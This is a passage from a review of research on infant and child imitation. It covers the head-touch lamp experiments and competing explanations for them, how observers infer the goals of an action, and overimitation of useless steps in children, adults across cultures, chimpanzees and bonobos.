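To apply this to the lamp, Paulus and his co-authors looked at how infants perform the head touch. Infants always put their hands on the table beside the lamp to steady themselves. The woman with free hands did the same, so infants saw something close to a movement they could make. The woman holding the blanket bent forward without support, which infants of this age can't do, so watching her activated their motor system less. The account also requires that the action produce a noticeable effect, such as a light, but it doesn't require the infant to know why the woman's hands were where they were.

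The researchers then varied the position of the woman's hands separately from whether they were free. They repeated the two original demonstrations and added three more. In one, the woman held her hands in the air as she bent to the lamp. In another, a large button fastened the blanket and her hands hung free under the blanket. In the third, she rested each hand on a soft ball on the table. Heimann and colleagues report that infants copied most when her hands were on the table, whether or not there were balls under them.

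Of these results, the one with raised hands is the hardest for the rational account to explain. The infants could see that the woman's hands were empty, so her choice to use her head should have seemed as free as before, but few of them copied it. The result with the balls is weaker evidence against the account, because the woman's hands were only resting on the balls and she could have lifted a hand at any time.

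In a later experiment, Paulus, Hunnius and Bekkering (2013, *Examining functional mechanisms of imitative learning in infancy*) mounted the lamp so that infants could lean towards it without putting their hands on the table for support. If the blanket matters only because it changes the woman's posture, it should stop mattering when infants no longer need that posture themselves. According to Heimann and colleagues, the difference between the conditions did disappear.

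### Objections to motor resonance

Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied to one of the 2011 papers, which had used the button in several conditions. The woman moved her chair before the demonstration to show that her hands worked. Buttelmann and Zmyj argued that infants may not have connected this with the head touch that followed, when her hands were out of sight under a blanket, as in the original experiment. Infants also may not know what buttons do. If they thought she was holding the blanket shut, the rational account would also predict that few would copy her. This is a fair criticism of the button, but it does not apply to the raised hands, which Buttelmann and Zmyj do not discuss.

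Another condition in the same paper seems to favour motor resonance more strongly. The woman, with her blanket buttoned, pressed the lamp with her hand without effect, then lit it with her head. An infant who cares about efficiency should now use the head, yet infants copied less than after the ordinary demonstration with free hands. Buttelmann and Zmyj object that the experimenters had switched the lamp off before handing it over, so infants who tried it by hand may have decided it was broken. They add that the rational account makes no clear prediction here, because the infant and the woman face the same constraint. This is hard to accept, because if a hand works for neither of them, the head is the best means for both. Their point about the broken lamp is more plausible, although Meltzoff's lamp was also off during his test and two-thirds of his infants used their heads.

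The best evidence against motor resonance comes from experiments in which the demonstrator's posture stays the same, as Langeloh points out. In the study by Zmyj, Daum and Aschersleben, the model's hands were on the table both when they were free and when they were tied there. If motor resonance explained the copying, infants should have copied about equally often in both cases. But 75% of the 12-month-olds copied when the hands were free and 25% when they were tied. In the blanket condition, which should have produced the least copying, 50% copied. The toy dog experiment is another example, since the adult moved the dog in the same way whether the door was locked or open.

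Whether infants can perform an action does seem to matter, however. In an experiment reported in *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence*, infants the same age as those in the lamp study watched a woman hit a cup with her elbow although her hands were free. On the rational account, infants should copy an odd, unforced action like this, but they hit the cup with their hands. Older infants tried to use their elbows and had trouble doing it. The results show that an adult's free choice of an odd means is not enough to make infants copy it. They can't show whether a constraint would have made a difference, because the experiment had no condition in which the woman had to use her elbow.

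Langeloh, Buttelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Mu Power in Response to Unusual Actions Is Context-Dependent in 1-Year-Olds*, measured the mu rhythm in infants' brain activity. Infants watched short videos of adults whose hands were free or tied, then saw a picture of the same adult using a head or a hand to turn on a lamp or a sound box. If the mu rhythm weakens because an action matches what infants do themselves, it should weaken more for the familiar hand action. If it weakens because infants have to revise a prediction, it should weaken more for the head action, but only when the adult's hands were free. As the title indicates, the response to unusual actions depended on the context, which suggests that infants had registered whether the adult's hands were free. But these infants only watched, so the experiment cannot show that the same process determines what they copy.

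### Perceptual distraction

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed that the blanket competes with the head touch for the infant's attention. On their account, a woman wrapped from neck to waist in a blue blanket is such an odd sight that infants pay less attention to what she does with her head, and so are less likely to copy it.

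They tested 58 infants aged 14 months in four groups. Two groups saw the original demonstrations. For a third, the woman put the blanket on at the start of the visit and kept it closed with her hands through about six minutes of play, kicking a ball instead of throwing it. By the time she lit the lamp, the infants were used to how she looked and had had plenty of time to see that she wasn't using her hands. For the fourth group, her hands were free, but she put two boxes with red smiley faces on the table beside her.

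| Demonstration | Infants who copied the head touch |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Hands occupied | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Hands occupied, blanket familiar | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Hands free, smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The difference between the first two groups was significant and closely matched the original result. Infants who had got used to the blanket also copied significantly more than those who had not, and about as much as those who saw free hands. The rational account predicts the opposite, because the woman's hands were just as occupied as before, and more obviously so. Motor resonance does not predict this result either, since her hands were still off the table.

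A defender of the rational account could reply that six minutes of play without hands changed how the infants saw the head touch. They had watched the woman kick a ball that she would normally have thrown, and they may have taken touching the lamp as the next turn in a game of doing things without hands. Beisert and colleagues had no condition that would rule this out.

The smiley faces are much weaker evidence. Infants who saw them did not copy at a significantly different rate from either of the original groups. The researchers found a significant trend across the groups, ordered from free hands through smiley faces to occupied hands, but this is no evidence that the faces distracted anyone. The two outer groups are the same size, so the middle group's contribution to the trend cancels out. The published coefficient is 0.32, and it would have been 0.34 if all 15 infants who saw the smiley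 faces had copied, or if none had.

Beisert and colleagues also reinterpret the motor-resonance experiments. They suggest that raised hands and a buttoned blanket are odd enough to distract infants, whereas the balls stop being interesting once the woman has finished playing with them. This fits the results, but it is easy to say which sights were distracting once the results are known. If infants had copied less when the woman held the balls, one could have said that the balls distracted them.

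They also prefer a simple explanation because researchers have reported the same selective copying in chimpanzees and dogs. Chimpanzees raised among people copied an unusual action in 37.5% of trials when the human demonstrator's hands were free and 18.8% when they were occupied. Yet Paulus cites five experiments in which chimpanzees failed to choose between two people when only one could pass them food. So an animal can apparently copy selectively without being good at judging what people can do. That counts against the idea that selective copying must come from such judgements, though it doesn't show which simpler process produces it.

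### Where infants look

If the blanket distracts infants from the head touch, they might look at the touch for less time. Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues (2017), in *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction*, tracked the eyes of 34 infants aged 14 months as they watched the two original demonstrations. The infants looked at the action for about as long in both conditions, and so did 31 adults. Both groups mostly watched the head. Langeloh cites this study and two earlier ones as evidence against the distraction account.

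However, the infants in this study did not copy selectively either. This result fits the distraction account, which predicts that infants who are not distracted will not show the blanket effect. The study would be much better evidence against distraction if the infants had looked equally in both conditions but copied differently. Infants can also look at an action without taking it in, and the distraction account requires only that they take in less of it.

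In Heimann and colleagues' home and day-care study, half of the 16 children who saw the adult's hands also saw a blanket wrapped around the adult's body. These children behaved much like those who saw no blanket. But each group had only about eight children, and the study found no effect of covering the hands anyway.

### Changing the constraint within one session

Gellén and Buttelmann (2017), in *Fourteen-Month-Olds Adapt Their Imitative Behavior in Light of a Model's Constraints*, showed the same infants both kinds of demonstration. A woman switched on one box with her forehead and another by sitting on it. Her hands were free for one action and occupied for the other, either by the blanket or by an empty cardboard box she was carrying. Of the 82 infants, 70 provided usable data for both conditions, and they copied more often when her hands had been free. The difference therefore cannot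 come from keener imitators ending up in one group by chance.

The box-sitting task is a useful addition because the rival explanations don't easily apply to it. Nobody needs to put their hands on a table to sit down, and a woman carrying a box looks fairly ordinary. But the published comparison pools the two tasks, so it doesn't show how strong the effect was for the sitting task alone.

The effect also depended on the order of the boxes. Infants who began with a box that lit up copied in 22.5% of trials when the woman's hands were free and 5% when they were occupied. Those who began with a box that played a sound copied at almost the same rate, 13% and 12%. Gellén and Buttelmann suggest that these infants may have been too busy feeling for the source of the sound to copy her, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results.

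They also compared the first and second trials of each task. If the blanket is a distraction, infants should get used to it and copy more the second time, whereas motor resonance predicts no change. The paper reports a significant rise among infants who began with occupied hands, when it counts the whole response period, but the test it uses does not measure a rise. Its figures correspond exactly to two infants who copied both times, one who copied only the second time and 30 who never copied. The test was significant because the same infants tended to copy twice. Copying rose by only one infant, which is too few to choose between the theories.

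### How large is the blanket effect?

The head-touch experiments gave conflicting results on whether there is a blanket effect. The table gives the counts from five of them. The row for Gellén and Buttelmann covers only the infants whose first trial was the head touch with a light, which is closest to the original task. The row for Király and colleagues covers only the infants the woman addressed.

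| Study | Copied, hands free or visible | Copied, hands occupied or covered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 9 of 13 | 3 of 14 | 48 points |
| Beisert and colleagues | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 43 points |
| Király and colleagues | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 41 points |
| Gellén and Buttelmann | 4 of 9 | 0 of 13 | 44 points |
| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 | 17 of 37 | 0 points |

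The 2011 experiments on motor resonance also found the original difference, but the eye-tracking study did not. Forgetting can't explain why Heimann and colleagues found no difference, because 46% of the children in their study copied the head touch, about the same overall share as in the original experiment.

Small samples can produce this kind of disagreement. Take the result of Beisert and colleagues, 71% against 29% with 14 infants in each group. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to another, is

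√(0.71 × 0.29 / 14 + 0.29 × 0.71 / 14) ≈ 0.17, or 17 percentage points.

A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference of 43 points, or from about 9 to 76 points, so the blanket's effect could be huge or rather small. The same calculation for Heimann and colleagues' study gives an interval from about −25 to +25 points. A true effect of 20 points would fit both studies, even though the first looks like a clear success and the second like a clear failure.

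An effect of that size would be hard to detect with groups of the usual size. If 55% of infants copied when the demonstrator's hands were free and 35% when they were occupied, an experiment with 14 infants per group would have roughly a one in five chance of a significant result. For an 80% chance, researchers would need about 93 infants per group.

The four positive results in the table are also suspiciously close, lying within seven points of one another when chance alone should scatter studies this small much more widely. One possible reason is that smaller differences would not have counted as findings. With 14 infants per group and about half of them copying overall, a difference between groups has to reach six infants to be significant. Any significant effect in an experiment of that size will therefore be at least 43 points, even if the true effect is half as large. The original estimate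 is probably too high, though the true effect need not be zero, and differences in procedure may account for some of the disagreement.

### Which results favour which account?

Zmyj and Buttelmann later proposed combining two of the accounts. In their model, which Langeloh describes, motor resonance gives infants an impulse to copy, and an evaluation of the other person's situation can suppress it. This is reasonable, since the rational account never explained how seeing a movement leads infants to make it. But a model with both an impulse to copy and a way to suppress it can fit almost any pattern of copying unless researchers specify how strong each one is.

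The separate accounts are easier to test against each other. The table shows which ones would have predicted each result.

| Result | Reasoning about constraints | Motor resonance | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few infants copied when the woman held her hands in the air | No | Yes | Yes, if raised hands are distracting |
| Fewer 12-month-olds copied when the model's hands were tied to the table | Yes | No | Yes, if ties are distracting |
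| The blanket made no difference when infants could lean in without support | No | Yes | No |
| Most infants copied once they were used to the blanket | No | No | Yes |
| Fewer infants sent the dog down the chimney after seeing a locked door | Yes | No | No |

Each account predicts one result that the other two don't, but none of these results is very secure. Motor resonance predicts the result with the lamp that infants could reach without support, but that experiment found no difference, and a small experiment can easily miss one. Distraction predicts the result with the familiar blanket, which depends on a single group of 15 infants. Reasoning about constraints predicts the result with the locked door, for which the statistical evidence was borderline.

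## How do children decide which part of an action is the goal?

Observers have to decide which part of an action was the goal before they can judge whether the means is worth copying. Both sides in the dispute over the lamp assumed that the woman wanted to light it and used her head as a means, but an infant could have thought that she wanted to bow and that the light was a side effect.

Identifying the goal of an action is hard partly because goals come in layers. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, give the example of someone who reaches for a coffee maker to get coffee, which she wants because it will make her happier. Psychologists call this a goal hierarchy. Each layer is a means to the one above it, and details such as which hand she uses are at the bottom. If children see actions this way, they should copy whatever they put at the top and let the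 lower details vary.

### Ears and hands

Bekkering, Wohlschläger and Gattis (2000) tested this with a copying game for children aged about four to six. An adult touched one ear or the other, sometimes with the nearer hand and sometimes by reaching across the body. The children reached for the correct ear, but often with the wrong hand.

Clinicians already knew that children tend to avoid reaching across their bodies. An immature nervous system had been suggested as the reason, but it can't be the whole explanation. When the adult always touched the same ear, the children got better at using the correct hand, even though reaching across the body was just as hard as before.

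The researchers proposed that children break an action into parts and can treat only a few of them as goals. The ear ranks above the hand, so children aim for the ear and use whichever hand comes most naturally, usually the nearer one. When the ear never changes, they don't have to keep track of it and can attend to the hand instead.

Schachner and Carey describe a variation in which the adult made nearly the same movement but stopped beside the ear and grasped the air. Children copied the exact movement more often in this version. With no ear to touch, they seem to have treated the movement itself as the goal.

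### The mouse and the house

*Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals* (Carpenter, Call and Tomasello, 2005) found the same pattern in infants. An adult made a toy mouse hop or slide across a mat, with sound effects. If the mouse ended up in a toy house, infants usually just put it in the house and ignored how it had got there. If there was no house, they copied the hopping or sliding and the sounds. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that infants took the house as the goal when there was one, and otherwise the movement itself.

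Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra (2009), in *Sensitivity to communicative relevance tells young children what to imitate*, suspected that infants also consider what the adult is trying to tell them. If you already know that a friend's brother is coming to dinner and she says he is coming by bicycle, the bicycle is the new information. Similarly, an infant who already knows that the mouse lives in the house might take the hopping as the point of the demonstration.

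Thirty-nine infants aged 18 months took part, 13 in each of three groups. Each infant saw an experimenter make four toy animals hop or slide into a house, one after another, and had a turn with each animal. The groups differed only in what happened just before each demonstration.

| Before the demonstration | Copied the hop or slide | Put the animal in the house |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter chatted about the animal | 46% of trials | 100% |
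| She said that the animal lived in the house and put it there | 78% | 76% |
| The infant put the animal in the house unprompted | 37% | 92% |

Infants whom the experimenter had told about the house copied the movement much more often than the others. They also put the animal in the house less often than those who had only heard her chat, although they had seen her put it there twice as many times. They were therefore probably not just copying what they had seen most. They still used the house on three-quarters of trials, perhaps because it was in front of them and hard to resist.

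The lower figures for copying the movement may not reflect any copying. The experimenter always demonstrated the movements in the order slide, hop, hop, slide, so an infant who made every animal hop would have matched her half the time. In pilot tests, infants who saw a hop first had often kept hopping whatever the experimenter did next, so she began with a slide. Constant hopping can't explain the 78% figure, which is well above half.

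It is less clear that the infants responded to what the experimenter had told them rather than to what they knew. Southgate and colleagues point to the infants who found the house for themselves, who did not copy the movement more even though they also knew about the house. But these infants had just practised putting the animal straight into the house, and may have simply repeated that. A better comparison would have let infants watch the experimenter put the animal in the house without addressing them.

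### When the movement is the goal

Schachner and Carey showed 128 adults a cartoon character called Tim and asked what they thought his goal was. Tim jumped, slid to one side and came back, then did the same on the other side. For 26 of the adults, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, so Tim appeared to be sorting the balls by colour. All 26 said that he intended to sort them. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 50 said that he simply intended to make the movements, and 33 supplied an outcome not shown on screen, such as getting over a fence or reaching something in the air.

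These answers also shaped what people expected Tim to do next. Among the 43 people who thought he just wanted to move that way, 36 expected him to continue the pattern. Among the 26 who saw the same empty scene but thought he had an outside goal, 15 did, which is about what guessing would produce.

People might have described the movements only because they had nothing better to say. To check this, Schachner and Carey showed another group the same cartoon and also asked what Tim was keeping secret. Nobody said the movements were his secret, and most people said he had none or that they didn't know. In another version, Tim was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path. None of the 30 people who saw it said he intended to make the movements, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself.

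In their last experiment, Tim held a star and stood in front of a box with a star on it. When he jumped towards the box, none of 30 people said jumping was his goal, and 28 named an outside goal such as putting the star in the box. When he jumped towards it and then away again, 10 of 30 said he just wanted to jump about. With more jumps back and forth, between 10 and 13 of 30 gave this kind of answer, and it made little difference whether Tim ended up where he had started. That last result counts against a rival proposal that people focus on the movements when an action leaves the world unchanged.

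Schachner and Carey explain why an observer should conclude that a movement was itself the goal only when likelier goals fail to explain it. Any movement could be someone's goal, so before watching, the observer has to spread her expectations over countless possible dances, each of which is very unlikely. A scene with balls and boxes suggests only a few outcomes, and each is much likelier than any particular dance. If sorting the balls and performing a dance would explain the person's actions equally well, sorting is therefore the better explanation.

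### Slips and failed attempts

An action can also lack a visible result because it went wrong. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried to do something and failed. In one case, the adult pulled at the ends of a toy dumbbell that could come apart, but one hand slipped off. The infants pulled it apart, although they had never seen anyone do it.

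In Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), an adult showed infants aged 14 to 18 months pairs of actions that were followed by an interesting result. She said "There!" after some of the actions, as if she had meant them, and "Whoops!" after others. Infants copied the apparently accidental actions less often.

So infants do not treat a movement without a result as a goal if it looks accidental, much as adults discounted such movements when Tim was asleep. If infants can work out what the adult was trying to do, they can also explain a movement by that intended outcome, even though it never happened.

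### Testing the shared rule

These studies suggest that observers treat a movement as a goal if it looks deliberate and no outcome accounts for it. Schachner and Carey think this could explain some overimitation. A child who sees an adult tap a box for no apparent reason before opening it may decide that the adult had two goals, to tap the box and to open it, and copy both. She would then be reproducing goals rather than copying blindly. Later work on rules and belonging suggests that she might also see the tap as part of the activity.

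In *The role of context in “overimitation”*, March, Rigby Dames and colleagues tested the rule on children aged two to five. In their first experiment, an adult moved objects in odd ways, such as hopping coins across a table, either into a box or to an unmarked spot. She also made odd body movements, such as crossing her arms to rub her shoulders or making the same motion without touching them. In the second, the coins always ended up in the box, but on the way she hopped them either to plates of matching colours or to unmarked spots.

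The third experiment tested a simpler explanation, that plates and boxes might distract children from the hopping, so they copy it better when there is less to look at. March and colleagues therefore kept the objects the same and varied only the route. The adult hopped the coins either straight to the box or to one side first.

| Experiment | Copied the odd style when an outcome seemed to explain the movement | Copied it when none did |
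|---|---|---|
| Movement ends at a box or touches the body, or does neither | 44% | 77% |
| Coins stop at plates on the way, or at unmarked spots | 47% | 71% |
| Coins go straight to the box, or take a detour | 59% | 76% |

All three differences are in the direction the rule predicts. The third is the most informative because distraction can't easily explain it, but it is the smallest and only just reached statistical significance in a sample of 36 children. The experimenter scored the children on the spot, so she knew which demonstration each of them had seen. In the third experiment, an observer scored 40% of the data with her and agreed every time, but was in the room too.

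The third experiment also shows that the rule depends heavily on what "accounts for" means. Hopping is an odd way to move a coin whether it goes straight to the box or takes a detour. The box explains why the coin travels towards it, but not why it hops. If children copied every feature that no outcome required, they would have copied the hop equally often on both routes. Perhaps they copied it more often on the detour because an unexplained detour makes the whole performance look like a game.

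The mouse didn't need to hop to get into the house, yet infants usually left the hop out. Infants in the original lamp experiment didn't need to use their heads to light the lamp either, yet most of them copied the head touch when the woman's hands had been free. If any visible outcome were enough to explain a movement, infants should have ignored the head touch, but if an outcome explained only the movements it required, they should have copied the hop.

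The two results could be reconciled if children take an outcome to explain any reasonable way of reaching it, even one that isn't the best. Hopping is a fairly ordinary way for a toy mouse to travel, while bending down to press a lamp with your forehead is strange. This is plausible, but the rule can fit either result unless researchers can say in advance how strange a movement has to be before the outcome no longer explains it.

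It also leaves out what the child already knows. Southgate and colleagues did not change the house or the hop, so the house explained the hop equally well in every group, but infants copied the hop more when the experimenter had already told them about the house. The game with one ear may be a similar case. The adult still touched an ear, but the children no longer learned anything from the choice of ear, and they copied the hand better. Southgate and colleagues suggest that using only one house may likewise have raised copying in their study, where infants matched the movement on 46% of trials even without advance information, compared with 15% in Carpenter and colleagues' study. Some of these differences may simply reflect what the infants were paying attention to.

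March and colleagues acknowledge a finding that the rule does not predict. Children copy useless actions less often when those actions don't touch the container that holds the reward. Such actions do even less to open the container, so the rule predicts that children will be more likely to treat them as goals.

There is some evidence that children make the same inference as adults, rather than just copying in a similar pattern. Wakefield, Novack and Goldin-Meadow, whose study March and colleagues describe, asked children aged four to nine what a person was doing. The children were more likely to say the person was just moving when there were no objects for the movement to act on. But Wakefield and colleagues did not measure copying, and March and colleagues did not ask children what they thought the goal was. A stronger test would measure copying and ask the same children about the goal.

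### Where the rule could mislead an observer

The rule depends on which outcomes the observer can think of. Suppose a gardener taps a flowerpot to loosen the roots before lifting out the plant. A child who doesn't know about roots can't think of an outcome that would explain the tap, so she may decide that tapping is part of what gardeners like to do. If she copies everything, the plant comes out safely and her mistake doesn't show. It shows only when the situation changes, for example if she taps an empty pot, or skips the tap because she is in a hurry and tears the roots.

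An observer can also be too ready to imagine outcomes. When Tim jumped towards the box and away again, 12 of 30 adults gave him an outside goal, and about half did when he jumped more times. Some said he was hesitating over whether to put the star in the box, or teasing it. Those explanations could be right, but an observer who can always invent one will never conclude that a person is just dancing.

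Children who focus on a visible outcome can also miss other parts of an action that matter. A child who watches her father carry a lit candle slowly across a room may decide that he wants it on the table, run there with it and accidentally blow out the flame. Customs are especially easy to miss. In some places it is rude to pass food with the left hand, but a child who watches where the food goes may not notice which hand carried it, just as the children in the copying game reached for the correct ear with the wrong hand.

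## Who copies steps that are visibly useless?

Infants who lit the lamp with their heads were copying an odd method that worked. Older children also copy steps that visibly do nothing. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, came across this while testing whether chimpanzees copy less when they can see how a device works.

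### The opaque box and the clear box

The experiment used two boxes, 20 centimetres along each side, that were identical except that one was opaque and the other was clear plastic. Each had a hole in the top behind a sliding bolt and a hole in the front behind a small door. The front hole led into a tube with a reward at the bottom. The top hole was useless because a plastic barrier inside the box separated it from the tube.

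The experimenter hit the bolt three times with a metal stick, pushed or dragged it out of the way and put the stick into the top hole, where it struck the barrier. She then opened the door, put the stick into the front hole and pulled out the reward. Only the steps at the front helped her get it. Observers could not tell this from the opaque box, but with the clear one they could see the stick hit the barrier. The tube was black in both boxes, so nobody could see the reward and aim for it.

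Horner and Whiten first tested 12 chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each chimpanzee watched three demonstrations before its first turn and one more before each of the next two. After a break of 20 to 30 minutes, it repeated the procedure with the other box. The researchers then tested 16 children aged three and four at two Scottish nurseries, with a sticker as the reward instead of food. For each participant, they calculated the percentage of stick insertions that went into the useless hole. Someone who used each hole once would score 50%. The table gives the median for each group.

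| Group | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 0% | 8% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 75% | 80% |

The chimpanzees that began with the opaque box copied the useless step and largely dropped it once they could see inside. Judging by the published test result, all six did so. Practice can't explain the drop, because the chimpanzees that began with the clear box mostly ignored the top hole from the start. This group also kept to the efficient method after switching to the opaque box, as if they remembered what was inside.

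Being able to see inside made no significant difference to the children. They nearly always removed the bolt and opened the door the way they had seen. The chimpanzees followed the demonstrated way of opening the door less strictly, and most never removed the bolt because they found they could poke the stick through a small gap behind it.

Two further tests suggest that the chimpanzees understood why the top hole was useless. In one, they chose between two rakes, only one of which would touch a piece of food when pulled. In the other, a clear barrier blocked one of two pieces of food. The median chimpanzee chose correctly 80% of the time in the first test and 75% in the second. Horner and Whiten did not give the children these tests. They relied on earlier evidence that children of this age understand such things, which is reasonable, but it means they assumed that the children understood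 this particular box.

The children had less social pressure to copy than the chimpanzees did. In a pilot study, children told the experimenter that the game was about copying and were eager to show her how well they could do it. In the main study, she therefore told each child to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, said she would not be able to see them, and left the room. A hidden camera recorded them. The children usually put the bolt and door back before calling her, so they were not leaving the box open to show her their work.

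The groups differed in other ways, though. The chimpanzees regularly had food puzzles to solve at the sanctuary, so they may have been more used to looking for the quickest way to the food. They also watched a human, and might have copied another chimpanzee more faithfully.

### What counts as overimitation

In 2007, Lyons, Young and Keil named this behaviour overimitation. Some researchers dislike the word because it suggests that children do more than they saw, when they actually copy what they saw quite exactly. Hoehl and colleagues keep the term, mainly because so many papers already use it.

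By their definition, using the top hole is overimitation only with the clear box, where a child can see that it does nothing. Turning on a lamp with your forehead doesn't count, because it works. An infant who skipped the head touch would need another way to turn on the lamp, but a child with the clear box can skip the useless step without changing anything else.

Some researchers do not separate copying useless steps from other kinds of copying. Hoehl and colleagues mention a study by Over and Carpenter that gave children a single score for choosing the same tool as the adult, copying a useless action and performing the actions that turned on a light. A child's score could rise without any change in how often she copied the useless action. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, define overimitation as reproducing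 a whole sequence almost identically, which could include a sequence with no useless steps.

Copying useless steps and copying inefficient methods may still be related. According to Hoehl and colleagues, Yu and Kushnir found that children who did more of one also tended to do more of the other. Both may come from the same process, or some children may just pay closer attention or be keener to join in.

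Differences between the experiments may help explain why infants seem more selective than preschoolers. Experiments with infants compare an adult who had to use an odd method with one who chose it. Horner and Whiten never gave their demonstrator a reason to use the top hole, such as a jammed door, so their results can't show whether preschoolers would skip a useless step if the demonstrator seemed to have no choice.

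### From infancy to adulthood

Researchers disagree about when overimitation begins. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* dates it to around 14 months, while Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, say it is evident from age three or four. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap. The best-known example of copying at 14 months is the head touch, which is an inefficient method rather than a useless step.

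Some of the difference between infants and preschoolers seems to reflect a real change with age, not just the different tasks they are given. Gellén and Buttelmann found that the selectivity of 14-month-olds fades during the second year. Children apparently become less inclined to consider the demonstrator's circumstances when choosing what to copy, even as they learn more about those circumstances.

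Copying of useless steps increases with age. Horner and Whiten found no difference between three- and four-year-olds, but they tested only eight children of each age. Whiten and colleagues report that in earlier laboratory studies, children over six copied more useless actions than preschoolers did, and adults copied more than children. Hoehl and colleagues describe a study in which overimitation also rose with age among five- to eight-year-olds, who were shown simple, familiar objects. If children copied useless steps only because they didn't yet understand how things work, you would expect copying to decrease with age.

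### Visitors who did not know they were in an experiment

Adults in a laboratory might copy useless steps because they think the researcher wants them to. Whiten and colleagues avoided this by putting a transparent puzzle box among the games in a visitor area at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor started on the game next to it, a researcher posing as another visitor removed the bolt and struck the barrier under the top hole several times with the stick. She then opened the door and used a magnet on the end of the stick to pull out a laminated note. She laughed at the note, put everything back and walked away. She did this only once and didn't speak to the visitor.

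Of the 100 visitors who saw her use the box, 84 copied at least part of the useless sequence, and most copied all of it. Only 18 of 121 visitors who had not seen anyone use the box did any of it. The visitors also copied how she removed the bolt. She sometimes pushed it out from behind and sometimes dragged it from the front, and 78 of the 84 who removed it did so the way they had seen. Afterwards, all the participants said they had not realised they were in an experiment.

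The researchers did not assign visitors to the two groups entirely at random. Some reached the box before the demonstration could begin and were put in the control group. These visitors may have been keener than others to work things out for themselves. The study also left out anyone who failed to get the note. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap between 84% and 15%. However, some of the visitors who copied may not have noticed that the top hole was useless, since they had seen only one demonstration and the note was inside an opaque tunnel.

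Unlike the laboratory studies, this one found no difference between children aged four to nine, those aged 10 to 15 and adults. But the score for copying useless steps could only be zero, one or two, and the median in every age group was two, so adults had little room to score higher than children.

Adults can also drop useless steps quickly. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, showed 31 students a similar box four times. Three demonstrations included useless actions and one did not. On their turn, the students performed an average of between two and three of the five useless actions. An experimenter then pointed to a second box on a shelf, said it was for the next participant, and asked the students to check whether the reward was inside. With this box, they performed an average of half a useless action or fewer.

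McGuigan and colleagues conclude that the experimental setting strongly influenced the students. Yet the zoo visitors copied without knowing that there was an experiment. The students, unlike the visitors, had already opened one box themselves and had watched somebody open it the efficient way. The students also had a reason to be quick because they were doing the experimenter a small favour, whereas the visitors had come to play. Perhaps people copy everything when a device is new to them and leave out the useless parts once they know it and can gain from being quick.

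### Children in different cultures

Most early studies tested children in Western cities, where parents often show children how to use things. These children may have learned to treat whatever an adult shows them as important. In many hunter-gatherer communities, adults teach this way less often and expect children to learn by watching and trying. If overimitation depends on such teaching, children in these communities should overimitate less.

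Psychologists tested this prediction with children aged two to six from Brisbane, Australia, and from two Bushman communities in the Kalahari Desert whose families had recently been hunter-gatherers. An adult did something useless to each of three boxes, such as moving a stick in circles on top, and then opened it with the stick or another object. On average, the Kalahari children copied the useless action on 2.9 of the three boxes and the Brisbane children on 2.5. Children who saw no demonstration almost never produced these actions.

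Only 16 children saw the demonstrations, so the experiment would probably have missed a moderate difference between the two places. The experiment does show that young children copy such actions readily without much Western-style teaching. But the boxes were opaque, so the children may have thought the stick was doing something inside.

A second experiment included 62 Bushman children aged two to 13, 28 of whom could explore the boxes before the demonstration. Ten of those 28 worked out how to open all three boxes by hand. After watching the adult, all ten copied the useless action on every box and used the objects to open them, although they had just opened the boxes without doing either. Among the children who saw the demonstration first, those aged six and over copied slightly more than the younger ones, as in the laboratory studies of other children.

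In the Congo Basin, by contrast, Aka and Ngandu children without formal schooling overimitated only from the age of seven, according to *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (Frick, Clément and Gruber, 2017), which cites a 2015 study by Berl and Hewlett. School might encourage children to copy what an adult shows them before they understand it. But schooling can't be necessary for overimitation, because many of the Kalahari children who copied were too young to have had much of it.

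Frick and colleagues compared children aged 5 to 12 in a French city with children in a rural part of Serbia. Each child was given a pipe cleaner and a piece of string and had a minute to lift a small bucket out of a tall jar. Of the 208 children, 67 solved the problem on their own by bending the pipe cleaner into a hook. Some of the others then saw an adult wind the string uselessly around the jar before bending the pipe cleaner. About a third of them copied the winding, boys more often than girls. The researchers concluded that copying did not depend on the children's social and economic background.

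A third is a much lower rate than in the Kalahari study, where 12 of the 16 children who saw the demonstrations copied the useless action on every box. The task may explain some of the difference. The useless step involved an object that played no part in the solution, and the children had just failed and wanted to know how to succeed. The scoring was also strict. Children counted as copying only if they circled the jar completely with the string before touching the pipe cleaner. In these two comparisons, children from different places behaved similarly on the same task, while the choice of task seemed to make a large difference.

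### Apes and dogs

Apes seem to overimitate much less than children, if at all. In *Is Overimitation a Uniquely Human Phenomenon?* (2018), Clay and Tennie showed visibly useless actions to 77 children aged three to five and 46 bonobos. The children readily copied the actions, but none of the bonobos did. A sample of that size can't prove that bonobos never overimitate, but if even 10% of bonobos copied in this situation, the chance of finding none in 46 would be less than 1%.

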